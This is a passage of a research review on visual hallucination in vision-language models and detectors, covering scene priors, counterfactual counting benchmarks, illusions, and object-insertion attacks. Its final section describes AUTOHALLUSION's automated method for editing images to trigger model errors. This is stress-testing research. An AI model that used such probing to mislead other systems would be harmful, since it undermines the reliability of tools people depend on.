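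The researchers checked 300 of the questions by hand and found six errors. They judged 169 of the rest strongly incongruous and 125 borderline, so many of the questions involve only a mild conflict.

*ORIC* tested 18 VLMs, mostly small open models but including GPT-5, and two object detectors that accept any object name as input. Each VLM answered four wordings of every question. The table shows some of the results, with the POPE scores taken from the paper's supplement.

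| Model | POPE (macro F1) | ORIC-Bench (macro F1) | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.55 | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.61 | 29.1% | 11.4% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.87 | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.0 | 74.83 | 18.4% | 31.2% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 83.9 | 61.99 | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 85.0 | 72.48 | 8.3% | 44.9% |

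The scores fall by 8 to 22 points, much less than in the 50-question test. The balance between the two errors varies widely between models. GLM-4v-9B answered "yes" to only 23% of the questions, so it missed most of the objects and hallucinated few. Grounding DINO did the opposite, although a detector's balance depends on the confidence threshold for counting a box as a "yes", which the researchers set at 0.25. An incongruous scene makes a model less accurate, but the model's general tendency to answer "yes" strongly affects which error it makes.

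In the most informative comparison, reported in the supplement, Li and colleagues replaced the program's choices with random ones, separately for present and absent objects. GPT-5 reported 3.9% of the randomly chosen absent objects and 15.6% of those CLIP had picked as plausible. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 2.9% and 16.1%. GPT-5 missed 18.5% of the random present objects and 28.1% of the unexpected ones. The rise in hallucinations can't be explained by size, since an absent object has no size in the picture, but it could still be explained by resemblance to an object that is there. CLIP may pick "sheep" for a photograph that contains a cow, for example.

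Li and colleagues also sorted the errors that the three best models made in all four wordings by whether the misleading cue was the general type of scene, one or two companion objects, or a nearly complete set, such as a table laid with everything but a fork. The type of scene accounted for 23 to 25 of the 50 errors listed for each model, and they conclude that it poses the greatest challenge. However, it also accounted for about half of the questions in their hand-checked sample, so it was no harder than average.

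### Are the missed objects just small?

The benchmark takes its "yes" objects from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, so they tend to be smaller than POPE's. About 45% are small (under 24 by 24 points) and 14% are large (96 by 96 or more), compared with 28% and 37% in POPE. Some of the extra omissions could therefore be ordinary failures to see small objects.

Li and colleagues compared the share of present objects that four models found, broken down by size. In each cell, the first figure is for POPE and the second is for ORIC-Bench.

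| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.2% → 67.9% | 88.5% → 71.7% | 94.3% → 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0% → 70.0% | 89.7% → 77.7% | 96.4% → 85.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3% → 63.6% | 90.4% → 77.6% | 96.3% → 86.5% |
| Emu3-Chat | 68.2% → 38.7% | 81.0% → 56.6% | 94.2% → 72.0% |

Every model found fewer objects of every size on ORIC-Bench than on POPE, so the mix of sizes can't explain the whole drop. Its share of the drop can be calculated by combining this table with the size shares. GPT-5 found about 88% of the objects in POPE and about 72% of those in ORIC-Bench, a drop of 16 points. If POPE had ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes, GPT-5 would have found about 85% of its objects, so size accounts for 3 of the 16 points. By the same calculation, size accounts for between 16% and 23% of the drop for all four models.

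This is probably an underestimate, because the categories are broad. A "small" object could be 5 or 20 points across, and choosing from the smaller half of the objects in a photograph favours the lower end of that range. Unexpected objects may also be hidden or cut off by the frame more often.

Li and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from incongruity, not scale. That is fair for the gap between the two benchmarks, but it doesn't mean that size matters little. The three stronger models found 84 to 87% of the large unexpected objects but only 78 to 82% of the small objects in POPE. If a scene prior does most harm when the evidence is weak, the drop should be largest for small objects. It was for InternVL3 and Emu3, but not for GPT-5 or Qwen3-VL.

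### Degrees of fit

A model that wrongly answers "no" about the train may have overlooked it or mistaken it for something else. To rule out the first possibility, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, gave the model the coordinates of a box and asked it to name the object inside.

They used an image generator to replace one object in each of 1,862 photographs with others of similar real-world size. They then used a measure of word relatedness to sort the replacements by how closely their names matched the type of scene, such as "office". For comparison, they also had the generator redraw the original kind of object, for example a new laptop in place of the old one. They tested six open models with at most 7 billion parameters: KOSMOS-2, Molmo, xGen-MM (also called BLIP-3), Qwen2.5-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision.

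The models named about 80% of the original objects correctly and did as well with redrawn ones, so redrawing didn't lower accuracy. They named about 50% of the highly related replacements correctly, and about 40% of those with medium or low relatedness. Most of the drop therefore appears when any different object replaces the original, even one that suits the scene, and a poor fit lowers accuracy further. The replacements came from a much wider vocabulary than the originals, so some may be rarer, harder to draw or harder to name. The scoring was also strict, counting "truck" as wrong for a car, though it accepted "car door".

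Hiding parts of the picture provides stronger evidence. Moderate noise over the target lowered accuracy to about 50% for original objects and to nearly zero for the replacements. With the object obscured, the models tended to name what the scene would normally contain, which was right only when the object belonged there. When noise covered the surroundings instead, most objects became easier to name with moderate noise and then slightly harder with heavy noise, but objects with low relatedness to the scene kept getting easier as the surroundings disappeared. Noise around an untouched target also makes it stand out, which may explain the general improvement but doesn't explain why only the least related objects benefited from removing the scene altogether.

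Merlo and colleagues then examined how the smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, weighted the parts of the image while naming the target object. It gave the target more weight when its answer was right. It also gave more weight to objects that didn't fit the scene, even when its answer was wrong. The same happened on VISIONS, a set of staged photographs with no edited objects. The model may therefore respond to an object being out of place even when it can't name the object, although these weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

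### What a single object suggests about the scene

Even with its surroundings blanked out, an object is still a clue to the scene it came from. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much a model can infer about the scene from the object. They took 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts, and showed each one alone on a grey background.

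LLaVA 1.5-13B then chose the right scene from the eight options 58.6% of the time and InternVL3.5-14B 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many of their wrong answers were sensible, since the models' accuracy rose to about 85% when any scene in which the object appears in the dataset counted as correct. LLaVA told indoor from outdoor scenes 93.8% of the time, and InternVL 85.0%.

Three properties of an object made the right scene easier to infer: its size in the image, its *frequency* ($P(\text{object}\mid\text{scene})$), and its *specificity* ($P(\text{scene}\mid\text{object})$). A chair is frequent in living rooms but not specific to them, since bedrooms and kitchens have chairs too. Specificity had the largest effect, with an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubling the odds of a right answer in both models.

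When LLaVA misnamed the object, it still chose the right scene 41.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% when it named the object correctly. For InternVL, the figures were 31.0% and 60.4%. So a misidentified object can still lead a model to expect certain other things in the scene.

Vilas and colleagues also asked the models to name the object, with and without its surroundings. Adding the scene raised InternVL's accuracy from 76% to 91% but lowered LLaVA's from 71% to 62%. InternVL may have improved partly because the seven wrong options were typical of the seven other kinds of scene, so a model could often find the answer by picking the object that suited the photograph. It's less clear why a fitting scene lowered LLaVA's accuracy.

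### Monitors in the kitchen

One study shows, by accident, how these inferences can build on each other. In *EyeQ*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a VLM can tell where people are from the reflections in their eyes. They photographed ten people's eyes at close range in an office, in a kitchen and outdoors on a campus. They then cropped and sharpened the reflections and gave them in batches to three Gemini models. The three did about equally well, and the results below are for Gemini 3 Flash.

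In the kitchen, the model reported a monitor in 86% of the 50 trials and a desk in 82%. It called the kitchen an office in 62%. Two of the researchers compared every false report with the images. The "monitor" was usually a lit window or the bright inside of an open fridge, and the "desk" was a cutting board or countertop. These substitutions misnamed real objects, but the model also reported a keyboard in 46% of the trials, and nothing in the images corresponded to it. Across all three places, 293 of the 433 false reports were misnamed objects and 140 were hallucinations. This is a reason for caution about yes/no tests, which count both kinds of error as a wrong "yes".

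Lee and colleagues attribute the keyboards to a chain of errors in which the model mistakes a bright rectangle for a monitor, infers an office from the monitor, and then reports other things that belong in an office. Their system made this worse because each call gave the model the previous list of objects as text, without the earlier images, so the model couldn't check an old mistake against the image it came from.

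A scene prior alone doesn't explain every error. In the real office, the model often misidentified the bright monitor screen as a window, and it reported a person in 27 of 80 trials when nobody was there.

Lee and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, such as "The user is in a kitchen." Reports of monitors fell from 86% to 2% of the kitchen trials, and reports of desks and keyboards fell to zero. The model also found more of the objects that were there, reporting the tap in 56% of trials instead of 2% and the sink in 34% instead of 2%. Across the three places, false reports fell by about half, and those that remained in the kitchen were of objects that would fit there, such as a microwave.

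Some of the new correct answers may be guesses. Every kitchen trial used a room with a tap, so a model that assumed a tap would always have been right. Lee and colleagues reply that the model never reported the fork, pot or spatula, which it should also have named if it were guessing. That rules out indiscriminate guessing, but the model may still have guessed the larger fixtures that nearly every kitchen has.

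### What the wording contributes

Since one sentence can change the answers this much, some errors that look like effects of the scene could come from the question. Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, compared direct questions like those in POPE with indirect ones such as "Where is the clock in the image?", which implies that there is a clock. The indirect questions in their benchmark, HALLUCINOGEN, ask where an object is, what surrounds it, or what would change if it were removed. If the object is absent, the model has to say so to be correct.

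They tested eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier. On everyday objects, switching from direct to indirect questions lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 69.1% for Qwen2-VL, from 88.2% to 59.1% for mPLUG-Owl2, from 84.6% to 66.4% for Llama 3.2, and from 74.5% to 64.2% for LLaVA-1.5.

To test the effect of the wording alone, Seth and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise, so the correct answer was always that the object was absent. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer 69.2% of the time when asked where the object was, 15.2% when asked about its surroundings, and 10.1% when asked to imagine it removed. mPLUG-Owl2's results were similar. The wording alone can therefore produce most of the errors in such a test. The scoring may exaggerate this effect, because it counts an answer that accepts the premise of "What if we removed the car?" as a claim that there is a car, when a person might answer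 the same way.

This doesn't undermine the ORIC-Bench results, because all four of its wordings are direct questions about whether the object is there, and the comparison with random objects uses the same wordings for both. But it does mean we can't assume that an error rate from one style of question applies to another.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, set out to vary the prior and the visual evidence separately. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an out-of-place object, and made a second version of each scene with a typical object erased. They then kept the image fixed and strengthened what they call the contextual prior in steps. For the out-of-place object, they first asked the plain question, then repeated it after "I suspect there is no...", "I believe there is no..." and "I am certain there is no...". Because these statements come from the user, the experiment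 measures how much a confident false claim changes a model's answers, not the effect of a scene prior, even if both push towards the same answer.

The models they tested are the most recent in this section apart from those in *EyeQ*. Gemini 3 Flash answered 88.5% of all the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached 74.4%. GPT-5.2 was right in 97.6% of its "yes" answers but found only 80.5% of the odd objects. Gemini was right in 90.5% of its "yes" answers and found 92.5% of the odd objects.

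Wang and colleagues summarise resistance to the added statements in a score called PriorRobust. It averages the rate of missed odd objects and the rate of falsely reported erased objects over the four steps, and subtracts the result from 100%. Gemini scored 91.5 and GPT-5.2 84.6, while no open model scored above 66. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is suggestible, because the score also counts errors on the plain question. A model that missed 40% of the odd objects and reported 20% of the erased ones at every step would score 70, even if the statements changed none of its answers.

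To vary the visual evidence, Wang and colleagues kept the plain question and cropped the picture, first to the odd object and its neighbours and then to the object alone. Most models missed fewer objects as the crop tightened. In a further test on four sizes of InternVL2.5, this held even after the most confident false statement. Models could therefore recover many of the missed objects from the original pixels. But cropping both makes the object fill the frame and removes its surroundings, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Enlarging the object without hiding the scene would show how many of the omissions the scene itself caused.

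## When knowledge of a familiar object overrides what the picture shows

Besides linking objects to scenes, models learn what features an object has, for example that dogs have four legs and that the Adidas logo has three stripes. If someone edits a photograph to give a dog a fifth leg, the rest of the dog acts as context for the leg and pushes the model towards answering "four", even though the picture shows five.

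*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) introduced VLMBias, a benchmark that tests how VLMs handle such cases. Most of its pictures are *counterfactual images*, which show a familiar thing altered from its usual form. The researchers used an image generator to add a leg to 68 mammals and 23 birds and to change the logos on cars and shoes. They used code to draw flags with one star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column. They checked the generated images by hand and discarded unclear ones. The benchmark has 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes.

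The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests put a misleading claim in the question itself.

Vo and colleagues tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about 66 unmodified images correctly. On VLMBias they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted from common knowledge. The table shows the averages for each kind of image.

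| Task | Correct | Predicted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals with one too many | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Parts of altered logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Stars or stripes on altered flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Pieces on altered chessboards | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of altered game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.44% | 43.45% |

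The illusions raise the overall score because they come with yes/no questions and half of the illusions are unaltered. Without them, average accuracy is 11.4%, and 80.1% of answers match the prediction.

People who looked at an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time, so the extra legs were easy enough to see. The models' mistakes were also very consistent. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times, for a given question each model gave its most common answer about 93% of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 91%, but they were right 18% of the time.

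The perfect score on unmodified images shows that the models recognised the objects, but not that they counted anything. A model that recognises a Go board can answer "19" from memory. All five models scored zero on altered Go boards.

### What the bias rate measures

Vo and colleagues call the share of answers that match the predicted wrong answer the *bias rate*. Suppose two models are each given 100 pictures of five-legged dogs and count the legs correctly in 10. The first answers "four" for 85 of the dogs and gives another wrong number for 5. The second answers "four" for 30, "six" for 30 and "seven" for 30. Both models are 10% accurate, but their bias rates are 85% and 30%. The first seems to be answering from memory, while the second counts badly.

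The bias rate also includes some ordinary miscounts, because most of the edits change a count by only one. A model that misses one of five legs answers "four", the same answer it would give from memory. The illusion questions are yes/no, so each has only one wrong answer, and the bias rate is the same as the error rate.

A further test shows that a high bias rate can mask an inability to count. The researchers gave two models a pair of labelled examples, one animal with four legs and one with five, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, so it could often count the legs correctly once the prompt gave it a reason not to answer "four". The bias rate of o4-mini fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, because it mostly replaced "four" with other wrong numbers.

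### Removing the rest of the picture

If recognising the object prompts the familiar answer, hiding the parts that identify it should help. Vo and colleagues kept only the relevant object from each photograph and redrew the other images so that the background disappeared or looked very different. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%, and the bias rate (the share of familiar but wrong answers) fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. Correct answers made up for only about half of that fall, and the share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%.

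They conclude that the background contributes significantly to the errors, but "background" here includes more than the setting. In a related test on animals, removing it meant cropping the picture to the lower half, which also cut away the head and much of the body. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of the picture matters, but not whether the setting does, since a five-legged dog might cause as many errors in a kitchen as in a park.

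The size of the altered part seems to matter too. Models scored 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which fill much less of the picture. This fits the earlier point that expectations do the most harm when the local evidence is weak. Enlarging the whole image raised accuracy only slightly, from 15.43% at the smallest size to 18.28% at the largest.

In the patterned grids, the expectation comes from the picture itself. Each grid has between 6 and 12 cells per side, and each cell holds circles or tally marks. The number of marks is one at the edges and increases towards the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, for example with one circle too few, and the models had to say how many marks that cell contains. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Yet 56.02% of the wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

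This suggests that a model can form a misleading expectation from a single image, without having learned it in training. However, there is a simpler explanation for some of the errors. Neighbouring cells often contain the number that the odd cell should have had, so a model that looked at the wrong cell would often give the same answer.

### What remains inside the model

When a VLM answers "four", its image encoder may have failed to capture the fifth leg, or its language model may have failed to use that information. Vo and colleagues tried to distinguish these with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. They used LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that joins the SigLIP image encoder to a language model with half a billion parameters.

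They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and trained the probe to tell four legs from five at three stages of processing. They then repeated this with drawings of four or five rectangles. The last row of the table shows how often the complete model answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Where the answer came from | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
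| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The complete model | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The complete model output "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg, but the language model overrides that detection with memorised knowledge.

The probe shows that the encoder's output differs between the two kinds of picture. But the researchers made the five-legged animals the same way they had made VLMBias, by generating an ordinary animal and then having the generator add a leg. The probe may therefore have detected traces of this extra editing instead of the leg.

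The evidence that the language model overrides the leg is weaker. The probe was still right 89% of the time at the language model's last layer, so most of the information was still there. But the probe read an average over many tokens, whereas a language model produces its next word from the last token alone. Perhaps the information never reached that token, much as in the found-but-lost errors of image classifiers. The model was also poor at counting rectangles, where it had no familiar number to remember, so memory may explain only the further 16 points that it lost on animals.

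These results all come from one system that uses a very small language model. Researchers outside the companies that make GPT-4.1 and Gemini can't run the same test on those models, so the results are a plausible but unproven explanation of their errors.

### A second benchmark with larger changes

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these weaknesses with a dataset of 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects, from rabbits and cars to flags and mythical creatures. Each pair shows the ordinary version and one with a different number of some part. Many of the edits change the number by more than one, such as a giraffe with five heads, so a slight miscount wouldn't produce the familiar answer. Most of the numbers are small, because VLMs count small numbers best.

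Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose between four numbers: the correct one, the usual one and two others. With reasoning switched off, they averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The usual number accounted for 77% of the models' errors on altered images. If the models had picked wrong options at random, it would have accounted for about a third. Because the 77% can be compared with this baseline, it is better evidence of reliance on memory than the VLMBias figure.

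The newest models also had this problem. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

The average of 49.5% is still far above the 17% on VLMBias. But the models are newer, the edits are often larger, and four options make guessing easier, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure progress. The results for model size also differ. For two open models in VLMBias, the larger version had a higher bias rate than the smaller one. In CounterCount, larger open models generally did better, except in the Gemma-3 family.

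Models gave the usual number more often when parts were removed (64 to 67% of images) than when parts were added (22 to 36%). Bayes' rule may explain the difference. One of a dog's legs is often hidden in ordinary photographs, so seeing three legs is only weak evidence that the dog doesn't have four, while seeing five is strong evidence.

Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for what triggers the familiar answer. Replacing "this parrot" with "this animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the usual number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points and lowered the bias rate by 4.8. Telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw had the same average effect. Both gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

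They then measured *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, in two open models. When the model answered correctly, its last token gave the altered parts more attention than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B. To test whether this mattered, they increased the attention directly. A model computes a raw score $z$ for each token and makes the token's weight proportional to $e^{z}$. Adding $\log\alpha$ to the score multiplies that quantity by $\alpha$:

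$$e^{\,z+\log\alpha}=\alpha\,e^{z}.$$

If the altered parts had 10% of the attention and $\alpha$ is 3, their share becomes $0.3/(0.3+0.9)$, or 25%. In some settings, the researchers also blocked attention to the rest of the image.

Across 14 open models, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. The change added no new information, so the models must have been not using some of the usable evidence they already had. This modestly supports Vo and colleagues' account in a wider range of models. The gain is small even though Alzahrani and colleagues reported the best of 12 settings for each model, and they needed to know in advance where the altered parts were.

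### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent VLMs can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which could give them a chance to count. Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 by the length of this reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. After the longest reasoning, the models gave the familiar number less often but other wrong numbers more often.

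They attribute the decline to overthinking. However, the models set the length of their own reasoning and may have reasoned longest about the pictures where counting was hardest, so the decline could reflect the difficulty of the pictures.

Switching reasoning on and off for the same questions avoids this problem. Alzahrani and colleagues did this with four open models and found that reasoning helped these models a little. In a single run, it raised average accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points and lowered the bias rate by 3.2 points.

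Reasoning may help more when the task has a clear structure. Of the five models Vo and colleagues originally tested, the three reasoning models scored between 27% and 44% on the altered chessboards, while the other two scored about 9%. The reasoning models all scored below 1% on the animals.

Some models also don't always reason or examine the image closely when they can. o3 produced no reasoning for 36.1% of the questions. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for zooming and cropping, it used them on 29.66% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. Its accuracy across the tasks averaged 51.59% when it used the tools, though it may have used them mainly on questions where they were likely to work. On the animals, it scored 8.33% even with the tools. Models trained to point at each item as they count did far better at counting the animals' legs.

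### Illusions that aren't there

Famous optical illusions are another kind of familiar object. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles appear to differ in size because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. A model can learn from books and websites that the right answer is "equal", and give it without comparing the circles. Vo and colleagues therefore altered six such figures so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making the two circles different sizes.

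The five models averaged 78.02% on the original illusions and 23.74% on the altered ones. Four of them did much better on the originals. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 92.17% on the originals and 5.05% on the altered versions. Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered illusions, scoring 65.91% compared with 42.68% on the originals, which could mean that it tended to report a difference whether or not there was one.

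Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, had found a similar problem with simple drawings. He altered ten well-known illusions so that they no longer created an illusion. One showed two lines of obviously different length, and another replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He called these *illusion-illusions* because a system can mistake them for illusions.

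Of the eight models Ullman tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro were best at recognising the real illusions. They also treated most of the illusion-illusions as illusions, and nearly all of them when he began the question with "In the following visual illusion". The other five models did poorly on every kind of image, so their results are weak evidence about illusions.

The three leading models even described some of the plain control images as illusions, although Ullman included these only to check basic abilities such as comparing two lines. The study used ten illusions and one set of drawings, so it shows that the error exists but not how common it is. The added phrase was also a false statement by the user, and models often go along with false statements.

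Newer models do better on some versions of this test. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without reasoning. When asked which line was *actually* longer, or an equivalent question, the models gave the illusory answer 0.4% to 13% of the time. Watanabe also drew versions without the misleading arrows or circles, some with a real difference of 10%. Sonnet chose the larger side in at least 99% of the images with a difference, as did Haiku with reasoning. Haiku without reasoning did so in 77%. But these images lacked the parts that make the illusion recognisable, so the result doesn't show that the models would pass Vo and colleagues' test.

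When Watanabe asked how a figure *looked*, the illusory answers returned, even after he had told the models the truth. To find out whether these came from the picture or from memory, he reversed the misleading parts so that the illusion favoured the other side. For questions with two sides, he then computed

$$D=\frac{n_{\text{illusion}}}{n_{\text{illusion}}+n_{\text{other}}},$$

where $n_{\text{illusion}}$ is the number of answers naming the side that the illusion favours and $n_{\text{other}}$ the number naming the other side. A model that always says "top" is right for one version and wrong for the reverse, so its $D$ is 0.5. After hearing the truth, Sonnet with reasoning had a $D$ of 0.85, while Haiku without reasoning was near 0.5. Sonnet's answers must therefore have depended largely on the arrangement in the picture, though it may still have learned from text how people describe such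 arrangements.

For a few figures, the models seem to have relied on recognition alone. The Kanizsa figure normally shows three notched discs whose gaps suggest a triangle. Watanabe turned the gaps outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported one 90 to 100% of the time. In at least 94% of cases, they also described two still patterns as moving or shimmering, although he had removed the features that make people see motion. These models are almost two years newer than those Ullman tested and make the same error, but only on certain figures.

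### Scores of later models

Vo and colleagues later added results for GPT-5, which scored 30.72% on VLMBias, and Grok-4, which scored 17.71%. GPT-5's gain came largely from the chessboards, where it scored 84.72%, but it scored 4.76% on the animals with extra legs.

*Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) reports an informal test from December 2025 in which the model correctly answered all four questions about pictures modelled on VLMBias. Batra drew the pictures with a few lines of code. The six-legged cat was an oval on six evenly spaced sticks, with "Count carefully!" written underneath, and the chessboard held five circles. Models make the VLMBias error because they recognise a familiar object, and these drawings hardly resemble the objects they represent. The post also contains code for testing three real VLMBias images but shows no results for them.

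In October 2026, AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, listed a much higher VLMBias score of 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro. If that figure is right, the best models now answer most of these questions correctly. But the figure is secondhand and may be based on different questions or a different method of averaging. The VLMBias images have also been public since 2025, so a newer model could have been trained on them. Testing it on a new set of altered objects would show whether it can count correctly or has only memorized the answers.

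## Causing errors by adding or removing objects

Pasting a whole object into a picture or erasing one can mislead a model, even if the other objects are left intact. Unlike most computed pixel changes, this requires only ordinary image software, not access to the model's internals. It's harder to say why these edits work, because they change more than how well the objects fit together.

### An elephant in the living room

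In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) gave the best-known demonstration of errors caused by adding an object. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a photograph of a living room, and ran an object detector trained to recognise elephants. Then they moved the elephant and ran the detector again.

At many positions, the detector didn't report the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Its results also changed for objects that the elephant didn't touch. It failed to detect a cup and a book at several positions, and at one it labelled a chair a couch.

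To find out how common such changes were, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they matched the boxes from before and after the edit that had the same label, and computed

$$S=\frac{\sum w}{\max(n_{\text{after}}-1,\;n_{\text{before}})},$$

where $w$ is the overlap of a matched pair (1 if the two boxes coincide) and $n$ is the number of boxes. Subtracting 1 keeps the pasted object from counting as a change. Suppose the detector finds five objects in a room. After the edit, it finds the elephant and four of the five, each with an overlap of 0.95. Then $S$ is 3.8/5, or 0.76. A position counts as "affected" if $S$ falls below a chosen threshold.

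The pasted object sometimes had large effects at a distance, but these were fairly rare. With a threshold of 0.5, it affected 20.6% of positions, though much of that was because it covered the original boxes. Among positions where it covered none of them, it affected 4.5%. With a threshold of 0.99, the two figures rise to 75.6% and 22.4%, but that threshold also counts boxes that shift by only a pixel or two.

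### How a distant object can change a label

A detector labels a box using features from deep in the network, and each feature can depend on an area much wider than the box. The box is also rectangular, so it includes some of the background around the object. The features therefore mix information from the object and its surroundings, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call *feature interference*.

In one example, YOLOv3, a fast detector, labelled a partly hidden cat a "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't change the label. Also blacking out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat changed it to "cat". Then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog". The noise never entered the box, so the detector must have been using pixels from outside it. This is only one example, but it shows that pixels outside an object's box can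 affect its label.

A second route to errors is a clean-up step called *non-maximum suppression*. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, keep the one with the highest score and delete the others. Suppose a detector normally deletes a "couch" box because it overlaps a higher-scoring "chair" box. If the elephant's leg hides part of the chair, the chair's score may drop and the couch box may survive. The detector may then delete a third box that overlaps the couch box, even though the elephant doesn't touch that third box. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this chain as a partial explanation but didn't test it. Detectors in the DETR family don't use this step, but they mix information across the whole image, so errors can still arise by the first route.

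The scene prior may contribute too, since elephants and books seldom share a photograph, but it can't fully explain the errors. The elephant is about equally out of place everywhere in the living room, so its poor fit doesn't explain why the detector found it in one spot and missed it in another. The same kinds of error appeared when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object already in a photograph and pasted the copy elsewhere in it. Some of those errors look like effects of context, such as a cow's foot detected as a "remote" near a television, but others don't. In an informal test with Google's image service, moving a pasted keyboard changed how the service read the text on a distant sign. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that feature interference is the root cause of most of the errors, including those that seem to come from context.

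### Building a picture from the model's own expectations

The elephant was a more or less arbitrary choice. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, chose objects by first finding out what a VLM expects. Their procedure is automatic and needs only the model's answers:

1. The VLM under attack expands the name of a scene, such as "office", into a list of typical contents, and the image generator DALL-E 3 draws the scene. A second version of the experiment uses 126 MSCOCO photographs instead.
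2. Text questions, without the picture, probe which other objects the model expects among these contents.
3. The program edits the picture so that it contradicts the expectation.
4. The model answers several questions about the conflict.
5. GPT-4V-Turbo, another VLM, judges the answers.

If $C$ stands for the contents of the scene and $q$ for a candidate object, the second step looks for an object with

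$$P(q\mid C)\le\delta\quad\text{or}\quad P(q\mid C)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is small. This is a scene prior as the language model holds it, and the program uses it in three ways.

For *abnormal object insertion*, it pastes in the object that fits worst with the scene's contents as a whole, such as a cooking pot in an office, and asks whether the object is there. The expected error is an omission. For *paired object insertion*, it pastes in one of two strongly associated objects, such as a coffee maker and coffee beans, and asks about the other. For *correlated object removal*, it erases the object that fits best with everything else and asks whether the object is still there. The expected error in the last two cases is a hallucinated object.

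Some questions are about whether an object is present, and others are about where it is relative to something else. The program repeats the questions with extra text, such as the model's own caption for the picture. It counts a case as a success if the model gives a wrong answer or contradictory answers.

The table shows results for 200 generated scenes per experiment. Each cell gives the overall success rate, followed by the share of cases with a wrong answer about whether an object was present.

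| Model | Odd object inserted | One of a pair inserted | Expected object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V-Turbo | 96.0% / 62.0% | 99.5% / 60.5% | 93.0% / 68.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.0% / 75.5% | 100% / 99.5% | 95.0% / 77.0% |
| Claude 3 | 97.4% / 81.5% | 100% / 86.0% | 99.0% / 92.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97.7% / 87.4% | 99.7% / 98.4% | 97.1% / 71.4% |
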